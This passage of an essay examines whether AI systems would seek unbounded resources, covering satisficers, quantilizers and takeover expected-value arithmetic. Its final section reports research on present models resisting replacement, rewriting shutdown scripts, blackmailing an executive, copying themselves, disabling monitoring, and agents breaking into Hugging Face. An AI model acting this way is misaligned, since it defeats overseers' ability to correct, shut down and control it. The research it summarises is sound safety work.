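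Alex Mallen makes a related proposal in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. His main example is an AI that largely wants to help but is so keen to score well that it does sloppy safety research. Its developers could give it the high scores as long as they hadn't caught it behaving dangerously, and it might then do the research properly.

### Training an AI to be cautious

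Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train this kind of caution into four open models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", and trained each model to act as if it had been given the description. They tested the models on gambles in unfamiliar forms, such as with words like "likely" instead of percentages. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on worked examples instead. On the two Gemma models, training on examples did as well or better.

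The training also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards. The larger Gemma model became too cautious when a gamble was only slightly better or worse than the safe option. These results make it plausible that developers can teach risk aversion as a general trait. But the models were choosing between imaginary sums of money, and no one can safely test them with a real chance to take over the world.

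Without such training, newer models seem to be getting less cautious. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued this gamble at about 7.6 guaranteed tokens, while GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and remained more cautious. This is weak evidence about the models' own goals, because a model that calculates averages in a token game may not want resources for itself. But it suggests that developers who want risk-averse AIs will have to train them to be risk-averse.

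### Why a modest goal may not stay modest

Giving an AI a small task may not limit the resources it uses. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 to an AI if it has made at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. It makes them, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has miscounted. If each recount halves the remaining doubt, the first raises the expected value by 0.0000005, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The gains never reach zero, so an AI that cares about nothing else will keep counting, and may build better instruments to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with an AI that only wants a certain car to be red. It could always spend more energy checking the paint and defending the car against anyone who might repaint it.

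A goal of making a fixed number of paperclips limits how many the AI wants, but not how many resources it will use to make sure it has them. The AI might also see people as a threat while it is still making the paperclips, because they could switch it off.

Another suggestion is to build a satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this design is unstable. In his example, the satisficer's target is an expected nine paperclips, so a 90% chance of ten is enough. If it can rewrite its own code, an easy way to reach the target may be to turn itself into a maximiser, which will find a plan at least as good as any the satisficer could find.

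A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and is going on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she becomes a maximiser to meet her target.

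Another reader objected that Armstrong's satisficer is oddly designed. It would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because that averages ten. An agent whose value is capped at nine paperclips would reject this gamble and see no advantage in Sally becoming a maximiser, since a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to it. Armstrong agreed that such an agent behaves differently, but pointed out that it is already a maximiser with a bounded goal. It therefore has the problem of the endless recounts.

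Armstrong shows that building a maximiser could be an acceptable option for a satisficer, but other options may be acceptable too, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one it will choose. It might never consider building a maximiser if it takes the first good plan it finds, but it might build one immediately if it takes the easiest plan. Yudkowsky compares the second case to a very lazy person who can summon energetic genies, since summoning them might be the laziest thing to do.

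A third difficulty is Yudkowsky's point that one open-ended preference among many is enough to make more resources useful. How much this matters depends on how strong that preference is. Suppose an AI gets a value of 1 from modest needs that people already meet, and would get 0.1 more from owning everything. If a takeover has even odds and failure leaves the AI with nothing, attempting it is worth 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, which is less than the 1 it gets by cooperating. If owning everything added 10, the attempt would be worth 5.5 and the AI would rebel. Even the weaker preference gives the AI a reason to take resources that nobody defends, because it can do so without risking what it has.

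### Effort, limits and impatience

The most direct way to stop the endless recounts is to penalize effort. If each recount subtracts one billionth of a unit of value, the paperclip AI makes nine and skips the tenth, which would add slightly less than that. But the designers must also count the effort of any helper the AI builds, or the AI can hand over the work and count its own effort as zero. The penalty has to be large enough to prevent extreme plans, but a large penalty would make an AI give up early on difficult problems such as curing cancer.

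Designers could instead set firm limits, such as one laboratory, one kilowatt of power and one week, with no new AIs. If the limits held, they would stop the recounts and keep the AI from building maximisers or pursuing any open-ended preference. Writing them is hard, since an AI may find a similar plan that nobody thought to forbid. Armstrong considered a rule that a satisficer must never let its expected value fall below the target, and concluded that the satisficer would blind itself or switch itself off on reaching the target, so that no bad news could lower its expected value. Limits tight enough to be safe would also rule out many of the projects people want a superintelligence for.

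Discounting the future makes a distant prize less attractive. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that short-sighted agents don't choose confrontation even when people are quite likely to shut them down, because they won't sacrifice present rewards for future ones. Suppose an AI gets 1 a year by working for people. A takeover would give it nothing for five years and then 10 a year for ever. If next year counts γ times as much as this year, it prefers to keep working when:

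10 × γ⁵ < 1

This means γ must be below about 0.63. At that rate, a medicine that takes ten years to develop is worth a hundredth as much to the AI as one available today, so the AI would be a poor choice for long research projects. A larger prize would require an even lower γ.

Even milder discounting would make distant galaxies almost worthless. At 5% a year, 10²⁰ stars that took 1,000 years to reach would be worth about 1/200 as much as one star available now. The AI would then have little reason to guard its paperclips for a billion years or to satisfy an open-ended preference in other galaxies. But Earth is close, so impatience could make things worse for people once an AI had taken over.

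### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is designed to avoid strange plans without anyone listing them. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the quantilizer starts with a range of actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks them by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1 and 1,000 equally likely human plans for reducing cancer deaths, it would choose one of the best 100. A plan that no person would consider has no chance of being chosen.

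Picking from the best tenth of plans makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it was originally. Taylor proved that the expected harm is therefore also at most ten times what it would be if the AI copied the original range of actions. If the AI picks from the best fraction q, the limit is 1/q times. For example, if one human plan in a million would be catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing such a plan each time it makes a decision.

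Quantilizing answers Armstrong's objection better than ordinary satisficing does. Building a maximiser may be an excellent way to reach a target, but a quantilizer will almost never do it if people almost never would. It would also rarely cover the world in paperclip-counting equipment, and an open-ended preference could affect only how it ranks fairly ordinary plans. The weakness is that this protection depends on the starting range of plans. Some people do try to build powerful AIs, so a range based on AI researchers would make that plan more likely.

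Small risks also add up. An AI with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe per decision would have a 63% chance of causing at least one over 100,000 independent decisions. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions can have extremely good or bad results. They are also less useful because the limit on catastrophic plans applies to brilliant ones too. If one human plan in a million would cure cancer, the same quantilizer would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing it on each try. Designers could raise that limit by lowering q, but this would raise the limit on catastrophes by the same factor.

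*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research programme that goes further and tries to avoid utility functions altogether.

### Whether some AI would expand anyway

A modest AI would not prevent anyone from building an ambitious one. In the posts that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. In his scenario, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. An easygoing AI that can't solve hard problems earns less than one that can, and if one company stopped at the easygoing AI, a competitor would keep developing more capable ones.

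Growth strengthens the argument. Suppose 99 of 100 equally powerful AIs are content with what they have. If the other one doubles its resources every month, it will have more than the rest combined after seven months. Greenblatt similarly expects rapid industrial growth if even some of the AIs with power want it, unless they agree to hold back or other AIs fight them.

Effort penalties, firm limits, discounting and quantilizers don't answer this objection, because they affect only the AIs that have them. The objection is a strong reason to doubt that competition would produce only modest superintelligences, but it is weaker if somebody can stop the ambitious ones. Yudkowsky himself favours an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere. A modest AI could also stop its rivals, but it would need enough power to police every large collection of computer chips,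 including those that people own. People might survive under such an AI, but they would no longer be in charge.

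## Whether more resources mean proportionally more value for people

An AI built to serve people would have reason to acquire more stars only to the extent that they benefited people. It would have a strong reason to keep acquiring resources, perhaps including Earth's, if a galaxy of flourishing people were worth 100 billion times as much as one flourishing star system, but almost no reason if one star system already provided nearly everything worth having.

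### Twice the resources, twice the value

The proportional-value claim is that twice the resources, well used, give twice the value:

V(2R) = 2 × V(R)

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, defines one future as twice as good as another if a 50% chance of it, with human extinction otherwise, is as good as the other for certain. So anyone who thinks value is proportional to resources should be indifferent between ten galaxies for certain and a coin toss between twenty galaxies and extinction.

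The best case for the claim that value grows in proportion to resources assumes that a good life takes a fixed amount of energy and material, and that each good life adds the same value however many others there are. A second star like the Sun could then support as many good lives as the first and would be worth as much. In an online discussion, one participant challenged anyone who disagreed to say who was worth less than the others.

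Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, pointed out how much would be at stake if value did grow in proportion to resources. The reachable universe could support a huge number of happy lives, so every year's delay in settling it loses a great many of them. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, put the number of future lives at 10¹⁷ if ten billion people at a time live on Earth for the next billion years, each for a century. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that there could be 10⁵² lives of the same length if humanity settles space and runs minds on computers.

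Bostrom argued that standard utilitarians should care more about making eventual settlement likely than about speeding it up. By Ord's figures for the galaxies lost to delay, a year spent on safety is worth it if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than one in five billion.

### One person's income and the number of people

A person's well-being does not rise in proportion to their income. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults on how they felt at that moment. Average well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same improvement. Life satisfaction followed the same pattern.

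Earlier research had found that day-to-day well-being stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year, but it relied on yes-or-no answers about remembered feelings. Killingsworth found that well-being rose with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

If the line continued indefinitely, raising income 10,000-fold, from $50,000 to $500 million a year, would add only about 13 equal steps in well-being, one for each doubling. That is a long extrapolation, and the study compared people who already had different incomes, so it can't show how much of the difference in well-being money caused. If part of the benefit comes from being richer than one's neighbours, making everyone richer would help even less.

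However, resources can also support more people. Suppose a person with r units of resources has a well-being of ln(r), which makes life on one unit barely worth living. If N people share R units equally, their total well-being is:

N × ln(R/N)

The total well-being from R units of resources is highest when each person has about 2.72 units and a well-being of 1. That maximum is R/2.72, so it doubles whenever R doubles. The table starts with 100 people sharing 272 units.

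| Resources | Total for the same 100 people | Total if the population grows in step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times as much | 169 | 200 |
| 10 times as much | 330 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 times as much | 1,021 | 1,000,000 |

Killingsworth's result is therefore good evidence against proportional value, but only for a fixed population. Value could still be proportional in a growing population whose members never get richer. Giving each person ten times as much would raise individual well-being from 1 to 3.3, but the same resources would support only a tenth as many people, so total well-being would fall by two-thirds. Many people would still prefer the smaller, richer population, and they would have to reject the idea that a population's value is the sum of its members' well-being.

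People in a fixed population could also value resources in proportion to their amount if technology let them live much longer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years.

### MacAskill's gamble

In one imagined future, 100 billion people at a time live in the solar system, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and there is very little suffering. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars, so if value is proportional to resources, this utopia achieves roughly one part in 10²² of what is possible. MacAskill said in an online debate that this conflicted with his common-sense intuitions.

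MacAskill illustrates this with a gamble. People can have the utopia for certain, or they can take a 10% chance of one 20 times larger and a 90% chance of extinction. If value is proportional to size, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 utopias on average, so they should take it. He thinks something is wrong with that choice. Anyone who refuses must think the larger utopia is less than ten times as good as the smaller one.

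Repeating the gamble makes the problem worse, because someone who believed that value is proportional to resources would accept it every time. After ten gambles in a row, a civilisation would be 1,024 times larger on average, but the chance that anyone would still be alive is one in ten billion.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) reports a stronger intuition, that no future could be good enough to justify trading the utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If that is right, the best possible future is at most 1,000 times as good as the utopia, even though it could be 10²² times as large.

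Losing these gambles would kill everyone now alive, so a mother might refuse them for her children's sake, whatever she thought about the value of larger populations. A cleaner test would put nobody's life at risk. For example, a probe heading to a lifeless galaxy could either found one happy world for certain or take a 10% chance of founding twenty and otherwise found none. Refusing that gamble would be better evidence of diminishing returns, but it is much less obvious that refusing is right. MacAskill admits that diminishing value leads to serious problems of its own, and that he has no theory he is happy with.

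There is little evidence about what most people think. In informal polls reported in *Beyond Existential Risk*, people generally wouldn't accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. The paper notes that fear of death may explain this. The question was also about the length of one life, not the number of lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it isn't at all intuitive to people today that a society would be better just for having more members. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a proper survey on population size.

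### What people want for themselves and for the world

People who want only a limited amount for themselves may still want an unlimited amount for the world. Suppose a woman spends x dollars on herself and y dollars on a cause she believes in, and her satisfaction is:

ln(x) + y/1,000,000

Suppose a woman spends her first million dollars on herself, because until then each dollar does more for her that way, and gives every dollar after that to a cause. With $50,000 she gives nothing, with $2 million she gives half, and with $1 billion she gives 99.9%. While she is poor, money would appear to have sharply diminishing returns for her, but once she is rich, its value to her is almost exactly proportional to the amount she has. This could matter a great deal if, as *Convergence and Compromise* expects, advanced AI makes the people who decide society's direction millions or billions of times richer.

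So far, very rich people have not behaved like her. By the same essay's figures, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return.

People can also have selfish wants for which twice the resources would be worth twice as much. A rich man might want to collect ever more galaxies, or build ever more shrines to himself. If an AI's job were to fulfil people's wishes, it would seek as much matter for a galaxy of shrines as for a galaxy of happy families.

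### Why most views make a near-best future hard to reach

Moorhouse and MacAskill at first had some sympathy for the idea that a happy solar system would have most of the value of the best possible future, but they concluded that few plausible moral views support it. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve.

If value is proportional to resources, a mostly great future needs about half of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, even if people use each one perfectly. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. People would also have to choose nearly the best use for those galaxies, and some uses may be far better than others. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of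 love. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as a hint that the best experiences are far better than ordinary good ones, though they doubt he would have done it.

A ceiling on value doesn't necessarily make a mostly great future easier to reach. Suppose R star systems of happy people are worth R/(R + 1), so that one is worth a half and the maximum is 1, and suppose R star systems of misery are as bad as R happy ones are good. If humanity settles 10²² star systems and just one is miserable, the happy ones are worth almost 1 and the miserable one takes away a half. The total is just under a half, which falls just short of mostly great.

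One could instead subtract the misery from the happiness before applying the ceiling, so that one miserable star system would hardly matter. But a million galaxies of misery would then cancel a million galaxies of happiness, leaving a future no better than extinction, and adding a single happy star system would raise its value from zero to half the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that too strange to accept.

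There is a good case that near-best futures are hard to reach, but this doesn't show that value is proportional to resources. If value has a ceiling and misery is scored separately from happiness, adding a second galaxy of happy people barely changes the score, while saving the one miserable star system raises it by a half. An AI with this view would have little reason to expand for the sake of happiness, but a very strong reason to prevent misery anywhere it could reach.

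Someone who is unsure which view is right can't easily compromise between them. In one example, a person gives equal credence to three views, the proportional view and two that put a ceiling on value. The utopia has 0.0001 of the best future's value on the proportional view and 0.8 on each of the other two, for an average of about 0.53. She should therefore prefer the utopia to any gamble that offers less than a 53% chance of the best future and extinction otherwise.

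But this average assumes that the best future has the same value on all three views. If the utopia has the same value on all three instead, the best future is worth 10,000 utopias on the proportional view and 1.25 on each of the others, or about 3,300 on average. She should then accept a 0.03% chance of the best future. There is no agreed way to choose between such scales, though Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible ones give the proportional view extra weight.

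### Why curves look straight in a large universe

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger accepts that each additional happy person may add less value than the last, but argues that we should act as if value were proportional to the number of happy people. The people we can affect may be a tiny part of everyone who exists, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range.

Suppose value is the logarithm of the number of happy people everywhere. If there were only one happy person, adding a million more would raise value by 13.8, and adding two million would raise it by 14.5, which is only 5% better. If there were already a trillion, the same additions would raise value by about 0.000001 and 0.000002. The second gain is now twice the first, and only the ratio of the gains matters when choosing between gambles. Someone who refused MacAskill's gamble because of diminishing returns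 would have to accept it on learning that the universe already contained a vast number of other happy people.

Hubinger's argument relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he considers settled. Many physicists would disagree, but the argument works with any sufficiently large universe. It also depends on caring about happy people everywhere. Hubinger thinks caring about the number per universe is as odd as caring about the number per acre. The comparison is fair for someone trying to be impartial, but an AI built to serve the inhabitants of Earth could reasonably care about them and not about the total. He limits the argument to happy people and doesn't apply it to money, so it gives no reason to think a fixed population benefits in proportion to its wealth.

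Another difficulty arises if countless civilisations like ours face the same choice and reason in the same way. If they all took MacAskill's gamble and their outcomes were independent, a tenth of them would win, and the total number of happy people among them would double. But if the gamble were to switch on a superintelligence whose design is either safe everywhere or unsafe everywhere, they would all win or all die. That would be more than a tiny change in the multiverse's total if civilisations like ours made up much of it. Hubinger thinks they don't, because the multiverse is too large and varied. He may be right, but his argument is weakest for gambles on AI, which often have such shared outcomes.

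### When the value of a life depends on everyone else

On some moral theories, the value of a population isn't simply the sum of the values of the lives in it. Tarsney and Thomas prove that many of these theories still rank choices as if it were, when there is a large enough "background population" of other people or animals who exist whatever we choose.

Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, shows how this works. If nobody else exists, doubling a population without changing its average adds no value at all. But suppose Z others exist, with average well-being c, and someone adds n people with well-being w. The overall average changes by:

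n × (w − c) ÷ (Z + n)

If Z is much larger than n, the denominator hardly changes when n doubles, so twice as many people have about twice the effect. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several theories that value equality and for theories on which each extra life counts for less. They also find an exception, a theory that gives rapidly shrinking weight to people who are better off than others.

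They illustrate the effect with ten billion people today, whose well-being is 1, and 10¹⁷ future people, whose well-being would be 2. The background population has an average well-being of 0. There is an even chance of a catastrophe that would prevent the future people from existing, and the table applies their results to a one-in-a-billion cut in that risk.

| Background population | Share of present well-being worth giving up |
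|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% |
| 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Any, if lives simply add up | 2% |

The figure of 10¹³ is a cautious estimate for mammals since the dinosaurs died out, with small-brained and short-lived animals weighted much less than humans. 10²⁰ is roughly a lower bound for all vertebrates that ever lived, weighted equally.

With a background population of 10¹³, an average utilitarian would care much more about the catastrophe than with no background, but would hardly care whether it prevented 10¹⁷ lives or twice as many. Value becomes proportional only when the background is much larger than the population that humanity could add. Past animals might be numerous enough if humanity stays on Earth, but they are far too few if humanity could add 10⁵² lives. Proportional value on that scale therefore depends on a vast number of aliens. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe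 is at least 100 times larger than the part we could reach, so if civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence. They admit that whether any alien civilisations exist is entirely speculative.

Aliens could also make human expansion bad from an average utilitarian's point of view. By the formula above, new people raise the average only if they are better off than the background population. If the universe were full of blissful aliens, adding merely happy humans would lower the average, and adding twice as many would lower it further.

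One could avoid all this by counting only the lives that one's choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply with a case that makes this look foolish. Suppose Maria and Tom are both average utilitarians who ignore the past:

- Maria chooses first. She can create a person with a well-being of 0, who will be gone before Tom's turn, or one with a well-being of −1, who will live alongside the people Tom creates.
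- Tom then creates either one person at 6 or three people at 5.

If Maria creates the person at 0, Tom will ignore that person and create one person at 6, which gives Maria an average of 3. If she creates the miserable person, Tom will create three people at 5 to offset the misery, and the average will be 3.5. So Maria creates the miserable person. Yet both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, with an average of 3.75 for Maria and 5 for Tom.

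*Beyond Existential Risk* makes the opposite complaint, calling it absurd that ancient societies or distant aliens should affect what is best to do today. Someone who agreed could drop averages and ceilings and count each life separately, but that would make value proportional to resources again. Anyone who wants to be impartial between all possible people will therefore find proportional value hard to avoid. An AI that served only the people now alive would avoid it more easily.

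### Dividing the universe

People who disagree about whether value grows in proportion to resources might still be able to get nearly everything they want. *Convergence and Compromise* imagines that most people would be content with a happy Milky Way, while a minority thinks twice the resources would be twice as good. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies, in which case the minority would give up only one part in 20 billion of what it wanted.

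This could happen through trade even if the minority started with a small share. A millionaire who badly wants Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait can end up with most of them, since their owners would usually rather have the money. People who care about their own neighbourhood could sell distant galaxies for resources nearby, or for resources they could use sooner. Some groups could share the same resources. If one valued bliss and another wisdom, they could fill planets with people who were both blissful and wise.

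Trade works less well between people whose wants are all proportional. If two groups want to fill the universe with worship of different gods, every galaxy one gets is a loss to the other. The timing of a trade also matters, because someone who would spend her first million on herself and the rest on a cause is easy to satisfy while she is poor, but once she has the million, no finite number of galaxies would be enough. Threats could also spoil a bargain. Someone might threaten to create suffering unless others gave up their share, and carrying out even a few such threats could do more harm than the trades did good.

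People also need something to bargain with. The majority gets the Milky Way in this example because it starts with some control over what happens. An AI that had already taken control of every galaxy would have no need to bargain with anyone. People would get their share only if they had secured it earlier, or if the AI's goal included giving it to them.

### What an AI would gain from Earth

Suppose an AI serves only what living people want for their own lives. If those wants have a limit, more matter is worth nothing to the AI once it has satisfied them. If the benefit people get from wealth grows with the logarithm of that wealth, more matter always helps a little. In both cases, the AI gains nothing by consuming the people it serves.

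The result is very different if the AI adds up all possible good lives and gives existing people no special weight. Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, spread evenly over 10²² stars, come to 10³⁰ per star. Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, which would support nearly 5 × 10²⁰ of these lives, or more than 50 billion for each person now alive. They make up only about one part in 2 × 10³¹ of the AI's total, but they far outnumber the eight billion lives it would lose by taking the light. The AI would leave people their sunlight only if it valued each of them more than 50 billion times as much as a new life.

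A superintelligence that maximized total value would have an even stronger reason to act quickly. By Ord's figures, delaying a month for people's sake would mean more than 10⁴¹ fewer lives. Only a safeguard that didn't depend on total value, such as a firm rule against killing, could protect people from it.

A ceiling on value could also be dangerous if it applied only to good things. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a happy solar system might be close to the best possible future, while suffering could keep getting worse as it spread to more stars. A civilisation that filled 10²² star systems with misery would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy solar system was good. If the chance of this were greater than one in 10²², an AI with that view would expect humanity's survival to do more harm than good, and might decide to wipe humanity out. An AI that served what people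 want for their own lives would not do this, because nearly all of them want to go on living.

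## What present AI systems do when resources or survival would help

Some present AI systems can run programs, send email and break into computers. Researchers have used these abilities to test whether a model will protect itself, or take something without permission, when that would help it. Models sometimes do, but it is harder to explain why. A model that resists being switched off may be reasoning about its goal, like Omohundro's chess robot. It may also have misread its instructions, be playing a role, or be repeating a habit that was rewarded in training.

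### Models that judge their own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace one AI system with another. In each of 1,000 invented scenarios, the candidate's average score across several standard tests was higher than that of the system in use, by up to five percentage points. Each model answered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. An unbiased model would give the same answer in both roles, even if that answer was that a half-point gain did not justify switching.

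The researchers counted a model's answers as self-preserving if it chose to keep the old system when it was the old system, and chose to replace the old system when it was the candidate. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios.

| Model | Scenarios with a self-preserving reversal |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
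| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

Models defending their place often invented costs the scenario had not mentioned, such as the risks of switching, but as candidates they dismissed the same costs as negligible. They did this most when the gap was under two points, where either answer was easy to justify.

Role-play could explain much of this, since a model may argue for whichever system it is told it is without fearing replacement. To check, Migliarini and colleagues also had the models judge the scenarios as outsiders. The models' answers as the candidate generally matched their answers as outsiders, but the most biased models answered differently as the system in use. Simple advocacy would have slanted the answers in both roles. When the gap was small, however, gpt-oss-20b mostly sided with the system in use even as an outsider, so some of its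 inconsistency came from overselling itself as the candidate.

Instrumental convergence explains the result poorly. The candidate would do the same work better, so an AI that cared only about the work would step aside. More reasoning also made models resist less, when it should have made them resist more if they were resisting because they had reasoned about means and ends. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% on its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% on its highest. Some of that fall may have come from models recognizing that they were being tested, since telling the reasoning version of another model, Qwen3-30B, that it was in an evaluation lowered its rate from 33% to 20%.

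Directly ordering the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B to accept replacement cut its self-preservation rate from 77% to 32%, but asking it to be honest, helpful and harmless made no difference. In another experiment, the system in use was known to write insecure code more often than the candidate replacement. Of the six models tested, three became more self-preserving and three less, and all six still reversed themselves in over 30% of scenarios.

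Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score may not reflect good judgement. When given real models' names and published test results, it accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some with worse results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time, but accepted replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time.

### What a model takes itself to be

Gemini's preference for its own successor suggests that a model's resistance depends on whether it treats the replacement as a continuation of itself. Describing the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered Qwen3-30B's rate by 9 points without reasoning and 17 with it.

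Hao and Ho (2026) tested this idea in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* by training models to differ in what they say "I" refers to. They trained five versions of each of five open models. One version learned that it was its weights (the numbers set by training), and the others learned that they were a running process, a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. The training text stated only what the model was and what would end it, without expressing a wish to survive or a value judgement.

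Each version then considered proposals to permanently end one of these things without affecting the quality of its work. The table shows the change in how often each version refused proposals to end the thing it had learned to identify with.

| What "I" refers to | Change in refusals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The running process | +52 |
| The weights | +45 |
| The model family | +27 |
| The preferences | +24 |
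| The goal | +8 |

The models mostly became less resistant to losing the other things. The versions that identified with their weights usually refused to let a maintainer delete those weights, but they accepted shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over and only 18% of the time if an unrelated model would.

These models had no unfinished task that deletion would interrupt, so means-end reasoning is an unlikely cause of their resistance. The change that best fits Omohundro's account, refusing to give up a goal, was also the smallest. Versions that identified with their weights approved an extra copy of themselves that had no use 53% of the time, compared with 15% for the original models. A copy takes up computers, so this is a small case of favoring the use of resources that no task requires. But the models were only choosing between written options. Hao and Ho showed that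 training can produce this kind of resistance, but not that it produced GPT-5.2's.

### Shutdown scripts and blackmail

Other experiments gave models a way to act. The independent laboratory Palisade Research had models solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still disabled or rewrote it in seven. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied.

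Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that conflicting instructions might explain the resistance to shutdown better than a goal of survival. A painter told to finish a hall by evening, and then told that the building closes at noon, could reasonably wonder which instruction matters more. The fall from 79 runs to seven supports this explanation. Palisade responded in October 2025 with new instructions that gave shutdown priority over everything else. Resistance fell, but most models still showed some, and xAI's Grok 4 interfered with the shutdown script about 90% of the time.

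Ambiguity therefore explains most of what o3 did and little of what Grok 4 did. But it would be wrong to generalise from Grok 4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that most of the results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Unlike the models that judged their own replacement, these had a task that shutdown would interrupt, so it is more plausible that they resisted in order to finish it. But Palisade also found that models resisted more when it told them they would never run again. Shutdown would stop them finishing the maths either way, so the task alone does not explain the difference. They may have attached some value to running again, or have been imitating the many fictional machines that resist being shut down.

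Role-play is an even more serious concern in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several companies. Each model had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut it down that day. The researchers had removed the less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

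Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it reasoned in writing that the situation was real than when it reasoned that it was a test. This counts against the explanation that Claude was merely continuing a familiar story, although an inbox that contains both a threat and the means to stop it does resemble the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on human writing could guess what happens next. Unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation either, because an order not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour without stopping it.

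Anthropic's models now rarely resort to blackmail in this test. *Teaching Claude Why*, a follow-up from May 2026, reports that training on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered one model's rate from 65% to 19%, and Chin reports that more recent Claude models score at or near zero. That the stories helped is some evidence that models learn behaviour from the characters they read about. Chin also notes that Anthropic later found other harmful behaviour in similar tests, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. His conclusion that the motive behind the blackmail survives and now shows up in other behaviour goes too far, because helping with someone else's fraud does nothing to keep the model running.

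In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined OpenAI's o1. When o1 was given a strongly worded goal and found messages about its replacement, it tried to copy itself and interfere with the new model in about 2% of runs. It tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs, but in less than 1% when the researchers removed the strong wording. Apollo presented these as tests of what o1 could do, not of what it would usually do.

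### Taking access and information

There is less evidence about whether AI systems seek resources than about whether they seek survival. *Evaluating the paperclip maximizer* (He et al., 2025) describes a model that was told to make money and tried to copy itself. A copy could help it earn more, so the attempt fits Omohundro's prediction, but the test was designed to bring out such behaviour.

The largest incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than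 stealing the answers.

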